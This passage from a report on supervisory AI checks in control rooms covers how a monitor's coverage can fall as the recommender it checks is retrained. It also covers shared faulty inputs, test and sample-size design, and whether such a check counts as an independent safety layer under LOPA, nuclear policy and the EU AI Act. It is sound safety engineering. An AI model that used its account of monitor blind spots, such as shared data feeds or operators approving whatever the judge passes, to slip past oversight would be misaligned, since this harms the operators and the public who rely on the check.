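The extra training made the driver safer at every level of traffic, but made the car with its monitor less safe. With twice as many vehicles, the driver alone had 26% fewer crashes, while the monitored car had 18% more. The driver had learned to avoid many of the crashes that the monitor was good at preventing, and a larger share of the remaining crashes were too hard for the monitor to prevent. An engineer who measured the monitor's coverage on the second version of the driver and assumed it hadn't changed would have underestimated the fifth version's monitored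 crash rate by 39%.

A single stage of training could also have this effect. Between the third and fourth versions, in traffic with twice the pedestrians, the driver's crash rate fell from 0.68 to 0.64 per kilometre, while the monitored car's rate rose from 0.204 to 0.218. Each coverage figure is based on at most 600 crashes, so the drop in coverage from 70% to 66% could be chance. The fall between the second and fifth versions is much more convincing, because coverage dropped by 14 to 19 percentage points in all four kinds of traffic. But all five versions came from one training run, and another run might have gone differently.

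### What carries over to a control room

These crash rates can't be applied directly to control rooms. The car still drove very badly when training stopped, and Terrosi and colleagues offer their numbers only as proof that the effect can happen. Their monitor could brake by itself, whereas a supervisory AI has to persuade an operator. They also set up the replay so that false alarms couldn't cause a crash, so the monitor could not make any version of the driver worse.

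The mechanism carries over because it depends only on which failures remain. Suppose an update halves the recommender's harmful recommendations from 20 to 10, but mostly removes ones the supervisory AI used to flag. If coverage falls from 80% to 40%, the AI flags four and misses six. The same operator as before then lets through 0.4 flagged and 4.8 missed recommendations, for a total of 5.2, compared with 4.8 before the update. Without the second AI, five of the updated recommender's harmful recommendations would get through.

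Popov and Strigini's *Assessing asymmetric fault-tolerant software* (2010) explains that a checker's coverage depends on which system it checks, because the checker sees only that system's outputs. An improvement to the main system is certain to help only if it corrects some failures and introduces no new ones, which retraining a neural network rarely guarantees.

The driving experiment has had little follow-up. A repository record for the paper by Terrosi and colleagues lists only six Scopus citations, and no direct replication seems to have appeared by late 2026. The closest later result is from robotics. In *When Better Policies Leave Harder Failures*, Guan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a simulated robot arm to put a cube in a tray, while a fixed vision-language model judged from a picture whether the arm had succeeded. The judge had no influence on the training. One common failure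 was a "hover", in which the arm still held the cube above the tray floor.

Training raised the robot's success rate from 67% to 97%. The share of hovers that the judge mistook for successes rose from 31% to 50%, because more of the remaining hovers were below the rim of the tray, where the camera couldn't see the gap. But hovers became so rare that undetected ones fell from 5.0% to 0.9% of attempts. Guan and colleagues therefore confirm that coverage can fall as the main system improves, but they don't show that the whole system gets worse. They also saw more than half of the increase in the share of hovers missed when they refitted the robot's controller without selecting successful attempts, so part of that increase may come from their training procedure.

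### Planting harmful recommendations

The simulator trial proposed earlier, with planted harmful recommendations, can measure *c*, *w* and *s* together if the second AI gives its own verdicts instead of being made to miss some cases. The operators working without the second AI provide *u*.

The choice of planted cases can decide the result. Guan and colleagues first tested their judge on pictures in which every hover in the relevant camera view was above the rim, and it wrongly passed none. When they later made hovers on both sides of the rim, it wrongly passed 0 of 160 above and 148 of 160 below. Popov and Strigini warn that coverage of artificial faults may be quite unrelated to coverage of real ones. The best planted cases are therefore probably real mistakes that the current recommender made in long simulated runs, plus hand-written cases for dangers that have not come up yet.

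Test cases also become less useful once developers have used them to improve the checker. *Blind to What They Can Fix* (2026) covers a monitor for game-playing and other programs whose surroundings change. It reports that the first version of the monitor missed 42% of failures and the second missed 20% when the developers tried them on new sets of changes. A control room should set aside some harmful recommendations for the final test.

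Overall coverage depends on how many of the harmful recommendations occur in each situation, not on how long each situation lasts. Suppose coverage is 90% in routine conditions, which make up 95% of the year, and 40% in storms. Weighting by time gives 87.5%, but if half of the harmful recommendations come during storms, the true coverage is 65%. Popov and Strigini point out that using the wrong weights can make the estimate too high or too low, so the time-weighted figure isn't a safe lower limit.

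### Corrupting the inputs that both AIs share

Planted recommendations test whether the supervisory AI can recognise bad advice when its own information is correct. To test for common-cause failure, testers need a simulator that keeps the plant's true state separate from the readings it sends out. They corrupt one reading, send the same false value to both AIs and the operator's screens, and use the true state to work out whether the resulting recommendation is harmful. They can then compare coverage with and without the fault. Useful faults to test on a grid include a meter that reads low, an outdated breaker status, a bad wind forecast and a wrong line limit.

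In *Learning Run-time Safety Monitors for Machine Learning components*, Vardal, Hawkins and colleagues (2024) describe a systematic way to vary the severity of such faults. They add effects such as haze and blur to the images given to a model that reads road signs, at increasing strengths and in every combination. Two kinds of fault at five strengths each give 25 test sets. They then sort the sets by the model's accuracy. Above 70% the car can drive normally, between 40% and 70% it has to slow down, and below 40% it has to stop or hand over. In a control room, the same procedure could show how large a meter error must be before the two AIs start to agree on harmful actions.

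Results for random sensor faults should be easier to trust than results for planted design errors. Popov and Strigini discuss testing a computer under stronger radiation than it will meet in use. This makes faults more frequent without changing which kinds occur, so the measured coverage should still hold. Similarly, if maintenance records show how often meters drift, stick or lose their signal, testers can make these faults more common while keeping the same proportions. They can't do this for design errors, because nobody has a comparable record of the mistakes a future version of the recommender will make.

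### Silent trials beside live operation

In a silent trial, both AIs run on live data but the operator doesn't see their output. The trial shows how often each AI is wrong in the plant's real mix of conditions, without any risk from bad advice. Engineers simulate each proposal afterwards to label it harmful or sound. By then they may know about a lost breaker signal or a meter that needed repair, so they can find cases in which both AIs were wrong for the same reason.

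Engineers also need to label the recommendations that arrive without warnings. In the earlier example of 1,000 recommendations, 935 arrived without a warning and four of those were harmful. A random sample of 100 would contain fewer than one of the four on average, so engineers would have to simulate nearly all 935 to measure coverage properly. They should also use a different simulator from the supervisory AI's, or the labels will repeat its mistakes.

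A silent trial can't measure *w* or *s*, because the operator never sees whether the second AI has raised a warning. It also can't show how the plant would have responded to a recommendation that the operator didn't carry out. Its results can still be used to correct for the proportion of harmful recommendations in the simulator sessions, which is much higher than in real life.

### Retesting after an update

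Terrosi and colleagues conclude that developers need to reassess the entire system whenever the learned part changes. Developers have to collect the new recommender's failures and measure coverage on them, because the old list of harmful recommendations may consist of mistakes it no longer makes. Guan and colleagues recommend reporting how often the main system succeeds, how often it fails, how many failures per attempt go undetected, and what share of all failures those make up. In their experiment, undetected failures per attempt fell, but their share of all failures rose.

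The plant can change too. *Keeping Shielded Data-Driven Controllers Safe Under System Evolution via Model Consistency* (2026) describes a safety filter that used outdated values for a vehicle's mass and braking force. Collisions occurred mainly when the vehicle was heavy or its brakes were weak. Updating the filter eliminated the collisions, but the filter then intervened more often when the brakes were weak. A control room that corrects a line rating in the digital twin could also get more warnings, so it should remeasure both coverage and the false-alarm rate.

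A monitor that keeps learning after installation might need less manual retesting. *Streaming Failure Forecasting* (2026) describes such a monitor for robots. In one set of tasks, it gave an early alarm on 48% of failing runs, compared with 39% for one that did not keep learning. Its false-alarm rate was usually 8–9%, but rose to 19–37% when several changes happened together. Retesting would also be harder to organise, because the monitor would keep changing after each test.

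High coverage after a change can be misleading. In tests on a video game, the monitor in *Blind to What They Can Fix* raised an alarm on 97% of the changed games in which a program failed, but also on 73% of those in which the program still worked reasonably well. A supervisory AI that behaved like this after an update would mostly be reacting to the change. Operators may change too. Strigini and colleagues expect users to become more complacent or better at spotting errors as they get to know a tool, so *w* and *s* need remeasuring from time to time.

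### How many trials a claim needs

Suppose someone claims that the supervisory AI misses fewer than a share *p* of harmful recommendations. If its true miss rate were *p*, the chance that it would flag all *n* independent test cases would be (1 − p)ⁿ. To support the claim with 95% confidence, that chance must be no more than 5%, so

n ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p), or roughly 3/p

| Claimed miss rate | Cases needed with no misses | Cases needed with one miss |
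|---|---|---|
| Below 10% | 29 | 46 |
| Below 5% | 59 | 93 |
| Below 1% | 299 | 473 |
| Below 0.1% | 2,995 | about 4,740 |

The cases used to estimate the second AI's miss rate have to be independent. Guan and colleagues counted the 160 high hovers their judge handled correctly as 40 trials, because the hovers came from only 40 scenes. With no misses in 40 trials, the true miss rate could still be as high as 8.8% at 97.5% confidence. Similarly, a control room that tests 160 slightly different versions of one overloaded line learns little about any other line.

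Showing that a second AI is above the break-even point takes fewer cases. If it flags 16 of 20 harmful recommendations, the 95% confidence interval for coverage runs from about 56% to 94%, entirely above 43%. If it flags 8 of 20, the interval is about 19% to 64%, so the second AI could be helping or doing harm.

Claims about the whole control room need far more data. To show that fewer than 1 in 10,000 recommendations leads to a harmful action, a control room would need about 30,000 recommendations with no harmful action, which would take 104 days at one recommendation every five minutes. Combining two smaller tests takes less data, but the planted cases in the second must resemble the recommender's real mistakes. About 3,000 recommendations with no harmful ones would show that fewer than 1 in 1,000 is harmful, and 29 planted cases that never get past the operator would show that fewer than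 10% get through. Multiplying the two gives 1 in 10,000, with somewhat lower confidence. An update can invalidate this result, and Terrosi and colleagues call this kind of shortcut illusory for a system that keeps learning.

A trial comparing operators with and without the second AI also needs to account for the likely causes of failure. In the original example, the second AI lowers the proportion of harmful recommendations that get through from 50% to 24%. A trial would need about 50 harmful cases in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5% significance level. With the shared cause, the proportion rises from 50% to 52%, and detecting that increase would take nearly 10,000 cases in each group. If the shared-cause cases are analysed separately, the rise is from 50% to 80%, and about 36 cases in each group would be enough. These figures treat every decision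 as independent, so a trial with only a few operators would need more cases.

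## Whether the check counts as an independent safety layer

Engineers may be unable to count a second AI in the calculation that shows a plant is safe enough, even if trials show that it prevents harm. They count a protective measure only if it would still work after the others had failed. A second AI that reports to the same operator, often from the same measurements, usually doesn't meet that condition. Engineers may still be able to use it to support a claim that the operator will make fewer mistakes.

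### How a layer earns credit

Many chemical companies use *layer-of-protection analysis* (LOPA) for this calculation. A team takes one accident and one event that could start it, and multiplies:

accident frequency = frequency of the starting event × P₁ × P₂ × … × Pₙ

Each *P* is the probability that one layer of protection fails when the plant needs it. A layer that fails one time in ten cuts the risk by a factor of ten.

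Frederickson (2002), in *The Layer of Protection Analysis (LOPA) method*, reproduces an example from an early draft of IEC 61511, the international standard for safety instruments in process plants. A reactor loses its cooling water once every ten years, and the rising pressure could burst a column and start a fire. Automatic temperature control, an alarm that the operator answers, precautions against ignition and restricted access each reduce the estimated accident frequency by a factor of 10. A relief valve reduces it by a factor of 100, which brings the estimate to one accident in ten million years. But if a fault in the temperature control starts the accident, that control no longer counts as a layer, and the estimate is ten times higher.

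Multiplying the layers' failure probabilities is valid only if the layers fail independently. Bridges, Dowell and Massello (2026), two of whom helped to devise the method, call this its most important rule in *Key Issues after 30 Years of Implementing LOPA*. If the layers are not independent, a team has to use event trees or fault trees, which can represent a shared cause. Bridges and colleagues describe organisations that counted one shutdown system as two and got a better figure by ignoring the controller that both halves shared. Counting two AIs that share a data feed as two layers would be the same mistake.

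British regulators and companies wrote down what a layer needs after the 2005 explosion at the Buncefield fuel depot. Their 2009 report, *Safety and environmental standards for fuel storage sites*, requires a layer to be

- independent of the starting event and of every other layer,
- effective, which means that it can detect the danger, work out what to do and act in time, and
- auditable, so that people can keep checking that it still works.

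The draft that Frederickson reproduces also requires a layer to cut the risk at least tenfold and be available at least 90% of the time.

### Testing the supervisory AI against the criteria

For AI advice, the starting event is an operator carrying out a harmful recommendation. If the faulty meter on line B caused the recommendation, a supervisory AI that reads the same meter isn't independent of that event. The fuel-storage report applies this rule to alarms, so a site can't claim credit for an alarm from a tank gauge if that gauge's failure starts the accident.

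Giving the supervisory AI its own meter solves the problem only for that one accident. LOPA assesses each starting event separately, and the AI could be independent of the meter fault but still depend on the outdated breaker status that hid the outage on line C. A developer would have to check that the AI is independent of each cause.

The operator is harder to separate, because the person who would carry out the harmful recommendation also has to heed the warning. According to the fuel-storage report, if an accident starts because an operator failed to stop filling a tank, a site may be unable to claim that the same operator would respond to a later alarm. Britain's safety regulator, HSE, would also refuse to credit the operator's response if the operator relied on the control system's own sensor or had other demands on their time, according to Chambers (2016) in *HSE Experience of Incorporating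 Human Reliability into LOPA and SIL Analysis*. Relying on a coworker in the same work group doesn't help much, because Bridges and colleagues allow each group to count only once per accident.

A supervisory AI also can't act, so it is an incomplete layer on its own. The fuel-storage report treats incomplete layers as improvements to some other layer, and it discusses similar software that tracks tank movements and checks for stuck gauges. It doesn't accept such software as a layer, partly because the software relies on the operator who is already running the transfer. But a site may use the software as evidence that the operator will notice and correct mistakes. The report also warns against unrealistic claims where operators have come to rely on the software to tell them when to act, a form of automation bias.

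Auditability should be easier, because engineers can replay stored cases through the software. But the audit has to cover everything the layer depends on. Bridges and colleagues cite studies from several companies in which relief valves themselves failed 0.1–2% of the time, but workers had left a nearby isolation valve shut 1–4% of the time, despite a tag showing that it should be open. The committee behind an industry handbook therefore set the failure probability for this arrangement at 10% until a site could prove better. A supervisory AI's check can similarly fail because of a dead data link, a muted notification or an operator who has stopped reading the reports, and a coverage figure from a silent trial does not include these failures.

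Bridges and colleagues say that most of the companies they deal with have no programme for testing how people respond to critical alarms, although a human response needs validation and records before it can be credited as a safety layer. Bye (2026), in *AI and Operational Boundaries*, suggests randomly mixing bad advice with good to keep operators alert, which he calls a wild idea. In a simulator, this would also test how operators respond to bad recommendations.

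### How much credit the figures would support

In the earlier example of 20 harmful recommendations, the operator let 10 through without a second AI and 4.8 with one that had 80% coverage. That cuts the frequency of the starting event by a factor of 2.1, far short of ten. Even with perfect coverage, two would get through, so better software alone could only raise the factor to five. To reach ten, the operator would also have to heed at least 95% of correct warnings.

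Suppose that the 20 recommendations arrive over a year, that every harmful action puts a demand on the protection system, and that the protection system fails once in 100 demands:

| Assumption about the second AI | Accidents per year |
|---|---|
| No second AI | 10 × 0.01 = 0.10 |
| Measured effect at 80% coverage | 4.8 × 0.01 = 0.048 |
| Claimed as a tenfold layer | 10 × 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.01 |
| Measured effect at 40% coverage, with a shared cause | 10.4 × 0.01 = 0.104 |

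Claiming the check as a layer that cuts risk tenfold would understate the risk by a factor of nearly five at 80% coverage and more than ten at 40%. The claim would be especially dangerous if the company used it to justify a cheaper protection system.

The fuel-storage report allows a less strict approach that requires only "sufficient" independence. The team must then analyse how each part can fail, including the people, typically with fault trees. Even so, the team can credit a layer that shares components with the control system with at most a tenfold risk reduction. A supervisory AI could get some credit this way, though probably only by lowering the estimate of how often operators carry out harmful recommendations.

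### Standards and regulators

IEC 61511 deals with conventional safety instruments. The main international document on AI in this role is a technical report, ISO/IEC TR 5469, *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024). It covers AI inside a safety function, conventional safety functions around equipment that an AI controls, and AI used to design safety functions. A supervisory AI fits the first category if the plant's safety case relies on it. If the plant relies on its relays and trips instead, the arrangement is closer to the second, although the AIs in this design only advise.

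The certification company Nemko points out that TR 5469 provides guidance rather than requirements. Its successor, TS 22440, is supposed to supply the requirements. Part 1 of ISO/IEC's TS 22440, *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems*, covers requirements and became a registered project in May 2024. The comment period on a committee draft of Part 3, which contains worked examples, closed only in April 2026.

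Nuclear regulators have dealt with shared software faults for much longer. Since 1993, US Nuclear Regulatory Commission policy has required designers of digital protection systems to assess the effects of a common-cause failure. If the failure could disable a safety function, they must provide a diverse way of performing either that function or another that gives adequate protection. This backup may be ordinary equipment of sufficient quality. In 2023 the commission also allowed arguments based on how much risk the failure adds. The policy covers protection systems rather than advice, but designers of a supervisory AI should likewise ask whether the fault that misled the recommender would also disable the check.

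In 2024 the Canadian, British and American nuclear regulators published a joint paper, *Considerations for Developing Artificial Intelligence Systems in Nuclear Applications*. It starts from existing safety engineering and bases the scrutiny an AI needs on the consequences of a failure and the AI's autonomy. A supervisory AI has little autonomy, but a missed warning could still have serious consequences.

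*Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*, published in December 2025 by the American cybersecurity agency CISA and its partners in other countries, advises against letting language models make safety decisions in industrial control and recommends that people stay responsible. An LLM judge that only reports to an operator formally complies with this advice, but if the operator approves everything the judge passes, the judge is making the decision in practice.

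### The EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act places strict duties on "high-risk" systems. Sharma and Pursiainen (2026) explain in *Resilience Meets Autonomy* that these include AI used as a safety component in running critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, or water, gas, heating and electricity supplies. A safety component is roughly one whose failure could endanger people or property. The list covers power grids but not chemical plants, railways or airspace, although the Act can apply to some of their equipment through product-safety law.

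Article 14 requires the provider of a high-risk system to design it so that people can oversee it effectively. Those people must be able to understand its limits, notice when it misbehaves, stay aware of automation bias, reject its output and stop it. These duties were due to apply from August 2026, but the EU postponed them through a law known as the Digital Omnibus, which took effect on 27 July 2026 (*EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, National Law Review, July 2026). They now apply from 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as electricity supply, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

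A supervisory AI can help a company meet Article 14 for a high-risk recommender, because it points out suspicious recommendations and can give the operator a reason to reject them. It can't meet the duty by itself, since the Act requires oversight by people. Bye asks whether human oversight is possible without human insight, which is another argument for giving a reason with each warning.

The supervisory AI may also be a high-risk system. Its purpose is to prevent dangerous actions, so it is arguably more of a safety component than a recommender that mainly saves money. The Act exempts some listed systems that don't materially influence decisions, but a supervisory AI has to influence decisions to be useful. A company that seeks safety credit for its supervisory AI therefore strengthens the case for regulating it. Operators would then need a way to oversee the supervisory AI too, such as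 seeing the readings behind each verdict.

### Should the safety case rely on the AI at all?

Winther and Fredriksen (2025), in *Safe AI vs Safe use of AI*, argue that the check usually shouldn't count as an independent safety layer. They start with a plant that has a proven control system and a separate, verified safety function. The company adds an AI controller and a monitor that watches the plant and returns control to the proven system if something goes wrong. A bad decision by the AI might cause an unnecessary shutdown, but the safety function would prevent an accident. The company only has to show that the AI controller and monitor can't interfere with the safety function, and the AI can even keep learning.

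Bye extends the argument to nuclear control rooms, where the safety claim can rest on traditional systems if the AI's role is limited. He contrasts an AI that is right 94% of the time with nuclear equipment that must have failure rates of around one in a million. A conventional trip system is much easier to justify against that standard.

The argument works best where stopping is safe. A reactor can usually shut down, although it still needs cooling. A relay that trips an overloaded line protects that line, but the power moves to other lines and may overload them too. Air traffic controllers can't shut down a sector while aircraft are in it. The AI's error rate also still matters when there is an independent protection system. In the table above, doubling the number of harmful actions would double the number of accidents, because each action is another chance for the protection system to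 fail.

Winther and Fredriksen also consider plants without a separate safety function. In these plants, the monitor has to detect trouble in time, the old control system has to be able to recover, and neither the AI nor the monitor may disable that system. Whether this is possible depends on how fast the plant changes. In the design discussed here, the operator would have to carry out the recovery, but Winther and Fredriksen deliberately leave human-AI interaction out of their analysis.

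Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021) show how a monitor could earn credit instead. They provide templates for a *safety case*, a structured argument that links each safety claim to its evidence, and use a self-driving vehicle as their example. For every claim, the developers also list *defeaters*, which are reasons why it might be false. Defeaters for a monitor include inputs it shares with the AI, checks that finish too late, and a monitor that intervenes too readily and makes the wider system less safe. If the AI and the monitor aren't fully independent, basic LOPA would give the monitor no credit, but a safety case lets the developers justify some dependence and lower their confidence to match.

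Bloomfield and colleagues keep machine learning out of the monitor in their example, because a monitor needs more assurance than the component it checks. Bloomfield and Rushby (2025), in *AI Assurance Needs a Systems Engineering Approach*, accept AI-based checkers if they are diverse and "demonstrably more reliable than the systems they monitor". A second language model of similar accuracy from another company would not meet the reliability condition. A power-flow simulation is more likely to meet it, at least when the measurements it uses are right.

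A defensible claim for a supervisory AI would be narrow. For example, a grid company might claim that operators using the supervisory AI carry out fewer than 10% of harmful switching recommendations when the meters and breaker statuses are correct. The evidence would come from the simulator trials described earlier, and the claim would lapse whenever the AI making the recommendations changed. The company would not claim that the supervisory AI reduces risk when both AIs use a faulty reading.

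A supervisory AI may be worth installing even without any numerical credit. *Automation criterion for Small Modular Reactors* (Mascherona, Puisa and colleagues, 2025) explains that UK law requires companies to take every reasonably practicable safety measure, up to the point where the cost is grossly disproportionate to the benefit. A cheap check that halves the number of harmful actions could easily qualify. But the company shouldn't accept a weaker protection system in exchange. Chambers describes how fuel depots after Buncefield still relied on operators to control filling and respond to alarms, but added an electromechanical last layer that didn't depend on the operators.
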